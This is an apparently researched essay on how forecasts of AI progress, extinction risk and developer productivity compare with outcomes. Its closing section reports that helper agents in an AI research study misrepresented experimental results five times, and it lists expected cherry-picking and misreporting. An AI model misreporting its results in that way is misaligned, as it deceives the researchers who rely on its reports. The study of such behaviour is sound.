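The panel answered a different question from Hubinger's, but that does not explain the gap. Extinction would almost certainly kill over 10% of humanity within five years, so over the same period it should be less likely than a death toll that high. The panel's median for 2036, when Hubinger's decade ends, should lie between 0.3% and 2%. Even when the institute asked experts to assume rapid AI progress, they gave 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. Hubinger and the typical panellist therefore disagree by a factor of at least five.

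Differences in definition may explain much more of the variation among other people's figures. Scribner notes that some people who quote a probability of "doom" include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Someone could give 20% to losing control and 2% to mass death without contradiction. The panel's low figures are no easier to score than Hubinger's high one, so neither should be trusted more because it sounds more cautious or more reassuring.

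Smaller events offer a partial test. Harford points out that observable, lesser losses of money or life may reveal something about larger ones. Rosenberg and colleagues had their two groups search for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change the groups' minds. Sarma and colleagues recommend fixing in advance which developments should force a reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. One reason the test is only partial is that forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions has not correlated with their views of long-run risk.

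A person who gives extinction a 10% chance can say in advance what evidence would change that figure. Suppose they think a major AI accident by 2028 has a 60% chance if the world is on a path to extinction and a 20% chance if it is not. If no such accident happens, their estimate should fall to about 5%, and if one does, it should rise to 25%. Others can then check whether they made the change.

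## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked every year, whereas nobody can score an extinction forecast in time to learn from it. Most AI progress forecasts are about benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems for AI systems) or the date when AI will first manage a particular task. The record is now long enough to compare forecasts by AI researchers, superforecasters (people chosen for strong records in forecasting tournaments), AI enthusiasts and company leaders.

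When a forecaster gives probabilities for the full range of possible outcomes, the percentile at which each actual outcome falls helps show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, and whether their ranges were too narrow or too wide. For example, if someone gives a 90% chance that the best score on a benchmark will be 60 or less, and it turns out to be exactly 60, the outcome falls at that person's 90th percentile. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcomes are spread evenly across the percentiles. Outcomes clustered near the top show that the forecaster tended to underestimate progress, and outcomes clustered at both ends show overprecision, meaning that the forecast ranges were too narrow.

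### Early predictions

The pioneers of AI expected too much. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists these and many others, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because it leaves out predictions that came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes successes. It counts one among its five settled predictions, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But its editors choose the loudest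 public predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predictions, regardless of when they were made, put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. Experts' timelines were similar to those of non-experts and to those in predictions that had already failed. This suggests that the predictors had little evidence about timing and chose dates that felt comfortably far off.

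### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high school history essay, and received 352 replies. Scott Alexander scored the forecasts in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The panel's median date was too early for six tasks and too late for six, so the errors had no clear direction. Respondents had also given the years by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance of success, and Alexander found only one outcome outside that 80% range: AI had still not beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

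Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost entirely new respondents. By Alexander's count, AI had managed nine of the 32 tasks by 2023, all before the panel's median dates and eight before the dates by which the panel gave AI a 10% chance of managing them. The absence of late tasks means little, because the earliest median date was 2024. The eight very early tasks are better evidence that the panel was miscalibrated. If the panel were calibrated, AI should manage about three of the 32 tasks in total before their 10% dates, and if the tasks were independent, it would manage eight or more that early only about 1% of the time.

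The nine tasks were not independent, since a single product, ChatGPT, accomplished five of them. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the survey ended, and the researchers had expected those five tasks to take between four and ten years. AI had already accomplished three others when the researchers answered, including playing poker at the level of the World Series, which it achieved in 2019.

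Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years from the present instead of a date. The writer Charles Platt observed that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about thirty years away. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical task moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to fixed dates and seen no new evidence, and it would have moved six years if they had repeated the same number of years. Respondents in both surveys put tasks that sounded moderately hard five to ten years away. That worked in 2016 but failed in 2022, when AI was months from doing several of them. A good score in one period may therefore reflect luck about the pace of progress.

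Forecasts also varied by decades depending on how the question was worded. In 2016 Grace asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, it was 2138. Grace regarded these as two ways of asking the same thing. When she and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median dates were 2047 and 2116, still 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues note that these dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than those from just one year before.

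A respondent whose range would exclude the answer to the other wording of the question is probably too certain. The published curves don't show this directly, because analysts construct them from three pairs of a year and a probability given by each respondent. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. The width of a published curve therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices.

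Researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) cites AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind, among the hardest in mathematics, in about 2054, thirty years later. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The 2016 and 2022 panels had forecast that AI would produce new theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals in 2066 and 2037, respectively.

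Alexander found an even split between forecasts in the 2016 survey that were too slow and those that were too fast, but his tally covered only the results available at the time. Tasks that the panel had placed furthest away have since arrived decades early, which adds to the count of forecasts that were too slow. Physical tasks could still arrive later than forecast, which would add to the count of those that were too fast.

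### Superforecasters and specialists

Even skilled forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an early test in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, hired professional forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions across many subjects). They expected much less progress than occurred, and forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, AI experts underestimated progress by even more.

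The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the two groups on a larger scale. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity and shorter-run trends, as Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

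| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. This does not show that the experts were better judges of technology in general, because both groups overestimated progress in green technology and the experts missed by more. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32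 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the tournament's best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did far worse. But individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts did better than a typical participant. The choice of questions favored the formulas somewhat, since many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

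As the previous section mentioned, participants' short-run accuracy was uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk, so it could not show whose views to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion, even with incentives to share their best arguments. The superforecasters' misses on benchmarks are a reason to distrust their forecasts of AI capabilities, but they do not show that their low estimates of extinction risk are wrong. A person can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right about the risk of extinction.

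The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose estimates of catastrophic risk appeared in the previous section, has also begun to produce results. One wave in 2025 surveyed 277 experts (computer scientists, people in industry, economists and researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, 2025). In a later wave, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

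That miss looks worse than it was. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 hard problems at the time. The previous leading models had solved one each, three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When each problem is worth almost seven points, a model's score can exceed a forecast partly by luck.

The panel's other forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, stated per year) by the end of 2026, but the total was $100 billion by July. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize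 problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. AI did so 14 years before that deadline.

### People who already expected fast progress

If forecasters underestimated AI because they thought too little of it, enthusiasts should have done better. A survey by the website AI Digest tests this. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom AI Digest had recruited through social media and its newsletter, forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave a chance above 10% that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

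| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
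| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark medians were almost exact, and one was too high. The AI Digest forecasts were much more accurate than the Persuasion Tournament's, but the comparison is not quite fair because they covered one year and the tournament's covered up to three. AI Digest's respondents also benefited because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best scores on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-Bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. By May, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reported that a model had passed the median human expert on RE-Bench under a 32-hour time limit.

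Actual revenue was about twice what even this group expected. Part of the error came from the starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to keep growing two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the corrected start. It grew 4.8 times. The same group far overestimated the rise in public concern, expecting the share of Americans who ranked technology as their top concern to grow about fivefold when it rose by about half.

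The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI counts two correct forecasts and one miss, but the Brier score across the three questions was about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to support a stronger conclusion about the forecasters' accuracy. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

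Within the group, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate, even though most people underestimated AI that year. Those who expected such machines later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

Todd's experience was similar. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as one of its more bullish members and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for such misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by equal steps. If scores double at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one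 from 10% to 20%, so high scores can follow low ones sooner than equal steps would suggest.

Company leaders erred the other way, though not by much in Todd's assessment. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. This rule suits forecasts of continuous progress better than the boldest statements. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he predicted AI that could do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, regards this as the same prediction with a later date. Todd's rule would extend the 2024 forecast to as late as spring 2029, and it is hard to fault anyone for a forecast with that much leeway. AI Forecast Ledger, which scores only whether a prediction came true by its date,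 marks Musk's 2024 forecast as a miss, along with an early forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code. Scorers can therefore judge the same leaders differently depending on whether they measure delays or count missed deadlines.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, was about as aggressive as the company leaders' forecasts. It depicts AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Grouping them by category gives 58% to 66%, while the median of the individual predictions is 84%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors wrote the scenario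 around the course of events they considered most likely, not around a median. When delays can be much longer than any gain in speed, the most likely date comes before the median date, so progress should lag behind such a scenario more often than not. But they too underestimated revenue. They predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was around $65 billion.

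### Quantities that people overestimated

Outside benchmarks and revenue, forecasts of AI have often been too high. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of the percentile at which each result fell in the combined forecast. Across all the resolved questions, the percentiles were consistent with an even spread, so there was no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled. The forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of new research papers.

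The evidence only partly supports the interpretation that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Todd expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he considers that forecast correct. The small rise in public concern also fits this interpretation, but revenue does not. Some of the Metaculus questions measured progress poorly, as the analyst concedes. One set concerned the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT or soon after it.

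Applying a general correction such as "AI always moves faster than people think" to every question in the Metaculus tournament would have improved the benchmark forecasts and made the rest worse. A safety team that forecasts both what a model can do and how many people will misuse it therefore needs to check the direction of its errors separately for each.

### How wide the ranges were

There is much less evidence on whether forecasters' ranges were wide enough, because most published scores use medians. A large group's median can be close to the truth or far from it, whether its members gave very wide ranges or ones that were far too narrow.

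The Metaculus results show one sign that forecasters' ranges were too narrow. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, it would be four times as likely to fall between the 10th and the 50th. The forecasts were also weak overall, averaging 0.70 on Metaculus's version of the log score, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who treated every allowed value as equally likely would score zero. An earlier set of AI questions, answered by leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, gives weak evidence of underconfidence. On its 23 yes-or-no questions, the forecasters' probabilities were, if anything, not extreme enough.

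Todd is one of the few people who have published their own forecast ranges alongside the results. Three of his five forecasts were within his range or on course to be, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would do at least this badly about a quarter of the time. His latest revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

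Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, found a way to detect ranges that are too narrow without waiting for results. He asked readers for 90% ranges on questions about the future of AI, and showed that their ranges disagreed so much that at most half could be right. Suppose ten readers forecast a benchmark score. Five say it will be between 20 and 40, and five say between 60 and 80. Whatever the score is, at least five will be wrong. The highest possible hit rate on a question is the share of ranges that contain the value covered by the most ranges. Averaging this share over all questions gives the highest possible overall hit rate. If people give 90% ranges but at most 50% of the ranges can be right, many of them must be overconfident.

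The ceiling is generous because it assumes that every question turns out in whatever way makes the most people right. If the readers' central estimates and their own uncertainty both follow normal curves, a ceiling of 50% means that the spread between readers was about 2.4 times the spread each reader allowed for. This method cannot show which readers were overconfident, or whether the group expected too much or too little. If readers understood a question differently, some of their disagreement would be about what the question meant rather than about AI.

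A similar check on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel indicates that its experts' 90% ranges were probably too narrow, but much less so than those of Carlini's readers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. If both spreads follow normal curves of equal width, at most 90% of the ranges would contain the true value, and only if it always lay exactly at the centre of the group's estimates. If it typically lay as far from the centre as an individual expert's estimate does, about 76% would contain it. This calculation is rough because the published split is an average over very different questions.

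### What one fast period can show

Steinhardt's forecasters, the 2022 researchers, the Persuasion Tournament's participants, the expert panel and Todd all expected too little from AI, but their recent errors are only partly independent. They forecast many of the same abilities over overlapping years, and the same few advances caused many of the misses. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all depend on one underlying level of ability.

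How strongly the Persuasion Tournament's AI forecasts suggest bias depends on whether its four questions were independent. Suppose that each figure in the table of these forecasts is the chance a group gave to a result at least as good, or as early, as the real one. A calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated group would average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in 1,000 tries, and as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in 25. If the four amounted to a single question about the pace of AI, the chances would be roughly one in ten and one in four. The true chances lie somewhere between these extremes. The superforecasters were probably biased in either case, but the experts may only have been unlucky.

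Rapid progress also favours the forecasters who expected the most. Company leaders scored well in 2025 and 2026 partly because they always predict rapid progress, and someone with the same habit in the 1960s would have made the same errors as Simon and Minsky. They would show judgement by lowering their forecasts before progress slowed, but nobody has yet been able to observe whether the current leaders would do this. Likewise, people who habitually expect little change score well on most subjects, as the success of the no-change formula in the Persuasion Tournament suggests, but they did badly on AI.

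Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also biases the results. The best score on a fixed benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for the end of 2026 that is too low may be proved wrong in April, while one that is too high stays open until December. Someone who scores the settled forecasts in October will therefore find that a larger share were too slow than someone who waits for every deadline. Todd's review mixes settled forecasts with ones that are merely on course, and the Persuasion Tournament's result for the Olympiad was known in 2025 only because the event had happened. This bias doesn't account for misses as large as 94% against 32%, but it makes a simple count of misses unreliable.

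It is hard to tell from one period's outcomes whether forecasts were systematically too high or too low, or whether their ranges were too narrow. If a single surprise pushes ten benchmarks above a forecaster's 90% ranges, the ranges may have been too narrow, or this may have been the one period in ten when a calibrated forecaster should expect to miss. More benchmarks from the same year would not help decide between these explanations. Carlini's argument avoids this problem because it does not use outcomes. It is therefore the strongest evidence that people's ranges about AI are too narrow, though only for the readers who took part.

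Someone making a forecast today has good reason to start from the faster trend since 2024 and widen the range on both sides of it. They have less reason to adjust further upward for past underestimates, because that would count the same evidence twice. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate once he adopted the faster trend at the end of 2025. But Sarma and colleagues say the field still lacks enough resolved forecasts to test anyone's calibration about human-level AI. The next large set of answers from the Persuasion Tournament arrives in 2030. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Those answers will be more useful for judging the forecasters than another dozen benchmarks from 2025, because they will cover years that the present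 scores do not.

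## How well AI researchers predict experiments and their own productivity

Researchers forecast not only benchmark records and company revenue but also outcomes in their own work, such as which of two methods will work better or how much time a tool will save them. These questions fall within their field, and the answers can arrive within hours or weeks. Comparing these forecasts with the results tests whether expertise and quick answers are enough to make people accurate.

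### Picking the better idea

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers in natural language processing to predict which of two competing ideas would win on more benchmarks. The ideas and results came from conference papers, but the researchers saw only descriptions of the ideas. The 45 pairs covered five topics, including alignment, reasoning and AI agents. Five researchers judged the pairs in each topic, spending about nine minutes on each pair. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on the topic they judged.

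The majority vote of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. With so few pairs, the true accuracy of such votes could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%, which rules out strong skill but not modest skill.

Wen and colleagues also took the most accurate researcher in each topic, and these five were right 60% of the time. That figure is not evidence of skill, because the five were chosen by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average. Individual researchers sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, only somewhat more often than the 69% expected from five people tossing coins.

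These 45 pairs were probably harder than average. Wen and colleagues call them a "challenging" subset in their introduction, although their description of the method mentions only sampling by topic. They trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and it picked the winner in 77% of all 1,585 test pairs but only 64.4% of these 45. Researchers might therefore do better in ordinary work, where some comparisons are easy.

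The model's score also shows that the descriptions contained some usable information. Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 was correct about half the time on the full set, so it seems to have learned from thousands of outcomes. Few researchers see that many, since a single experiment can take weeks.

Nobody asked the 25 researchers how sure they were, so the study shows that they were poor at telling winners from losers (poor discrimination) but does not measure overconfidence. A researcher who felt 80% sure of each pick and did no better than the majority vote would have been overconfident by about 30 percentage points, but one who gave each pick a 50% chance of being right would not have been.

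### Forecasting one's own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most of those who used AI worked with the code editor Cursor and the Claude models of early 2025.

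The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. After the study, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Outside experts were further off, even though they had detailed information about the study and Becker and colleagues paid them for accuracy. Machine learning specialists forecast a 38% time saving and economists 39%. The payment was $50 × (1 − squared error), with a minimum of zero, where the error was in the ratio of time without AI to time with it. An expert who forecast a 38% saving would have earned about $20, compared with almost $49 for forecasting no effect.

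The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warn against applying the result to other developers or later models. Many of the causes were specific to experienced developers working on large, mature projects with high standards.

Months of experience barely changed the developers' minds. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, so a developer who finished a task with AI in two hours could not see how long it would have taken without AI. Weather forecasters, by contrast, find out the next day's temperature whatever they predicted.

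The developers overestimated the tools' benefit. The published forecasts are single figures without ranges, so we cannot tell whether the developers were also overprecise. The 246 tasks are not independent tests of judgement, because one mistaken belief about the same few tools could have caused most of the errors.

### Why the follow-up failed

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers METR reports a "speedup of -18%", and for the new ones −4%. The minus signs are easy to misread. METR measures

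change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative number means that AI *saved* time. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result excludes a small slowdown.

Some people then shared the larger figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that METR itself had called the data unreliable. The 18% figure also slightly understates the claimed boost, since someone who needs 18% less time per task completes 22% more tasks per hour.

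The data were unreliable because developers had come to depend on AI. More of them refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

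Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will measure a saving of only 8%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the time AI saves. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while waiting for one, which made their reported hours less reliable.

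Developers withheld tasks because of what they expected from AI, and the first trial had shown such expectations to be badly wrong. However, a reanalysis of the follow-up data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks for which developers had forecast a substantial saving. If that difference is real, the developers could partly tell where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

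### What METR now believes about speed-ups

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its own experiment very weak evidence about how much more. Its researchers have since tried several other methods, which measure different things.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of how much it increased the value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference arises partly because people take on new tasks when those tasks take less time. In a separate note, METR (2026) distinguishes the time saved on tasks people would have done anyway, the time saved on tasks they now choose, and the gain in value. A researcher who builds an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of five hours has worked 30 times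 as fast, but may have gained little if the chart was never worth five hours.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that they lowered their answers because they knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains. They may also have lowered them too far, or their work may suit AI less well. METR also reviewed seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

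Records of how people used AI cannot fully replace experiments. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, using a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but they cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI, and the researcher who made the estimates called them a soft upper bound.

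Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from a count of output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, this gives

gain in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent on code) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

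AI may also write longer code for the same job. If each function now takes 1.83 times as many lines, a rough figure from the 2025 trial, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times and the gain is about 2.1 times. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with it. In March 2026, the median answer in Anthropic's staff survey was a fourfold gain. Kwa's estimate leaves out help with work other than coding, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the staff overestimated.

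Later in the year METR sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. These estimates concern the progress of a whole company, which also depends on computing power, so they cannot confirm or refute what individuals say about their own speed.

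METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the newest experiment, a pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR chose the task, participants could not hold back unsuitable ones. However, the experiment only compares the two models and doesn't measure how much either improves on no AI at all.

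| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | time per task with and without AI | 19% longer with AI |
| METR, from August 2025 | the same, returning developers | 18% shorter with AI |
| METR, from August 2025 | the same, new developers | 4% shorter with AI |
| METR, early 2026 | self-reported speed | 3 times |
| METR, early 2026 | self-reported value of work | 1.4–2 times |
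| Kwa, mid-2026 | Anthropic researchers' output, inferred from code | about 2.5 times |
| Lorica on METR's assessment, autumn 2026 | pace of Anthropic's model improvement against its earlier pace | about 2 times (range 1.1–2.9) |
| METR, November 2026 | newer model against older model on one task | 1.8 times |

Most of the 2026 evidence suggests that AI tools now make developers more productive, so the trial's 19% slowdown is out of date as a description of current tools. Its finding that developers misjudged their own productivity has held up better, because no later study has measured both beliefs and actual time savings well enough to show that people now judge their gains accurately.

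### Forecasts about AI agents doing research

Developers in the productivity trial expected too much of AI. A group of researchers who forecast how AI agents would handle a research project both overestimated and underestimated the agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

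Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's coauthors answered a survey about what would happen. They knew how the agents were set up but not which research questions they would get. Some questions asked for a probability, and others only for what the respondent expected:

| Possible outcome | Coauthors' expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A paper rated "weak accept" or better | median probability 30% | no; the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 |
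| Minor findings of interest to the original researchers | median probability 60% | yes |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | yes |
| Obvious formatting errors | 7 of 11 expected them | yes; both papers broke the page limit |
| A loop of errors the agent could not resolve | 9 of 11 expected one | no, though the researchers had to patch one software bug |
| Cherry-picked or statistically massaged results | 7 of 11 expected them | none found |
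| Misreporting the success of an experiment | 4 of 11 expected it | none in the final papers |

Both probabilities were on the right side of 50%, and their average Brier score was about 0.125, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to both. Two related questions are far too few to establish forecasting skill. If each paper had a 30% chance of a favourable review, both would fail to get one about half the time, so the rejections are very weak evidence about whether 30% was accurate.

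In their other answers, most coauthors correctly expected the agents to show weak scientific judgement, but they underestimated how well the agents would handle engineering and how honestly they would report results. The agents debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments, and dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

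The respondents who were wrong were not necessarily overconfident. Nine of 11 is the share who leaned towards yes, and each of them might have been only 55% sure. Kirgis and colleagues report that respondents had low confidence in their predictions and disagreed widely.

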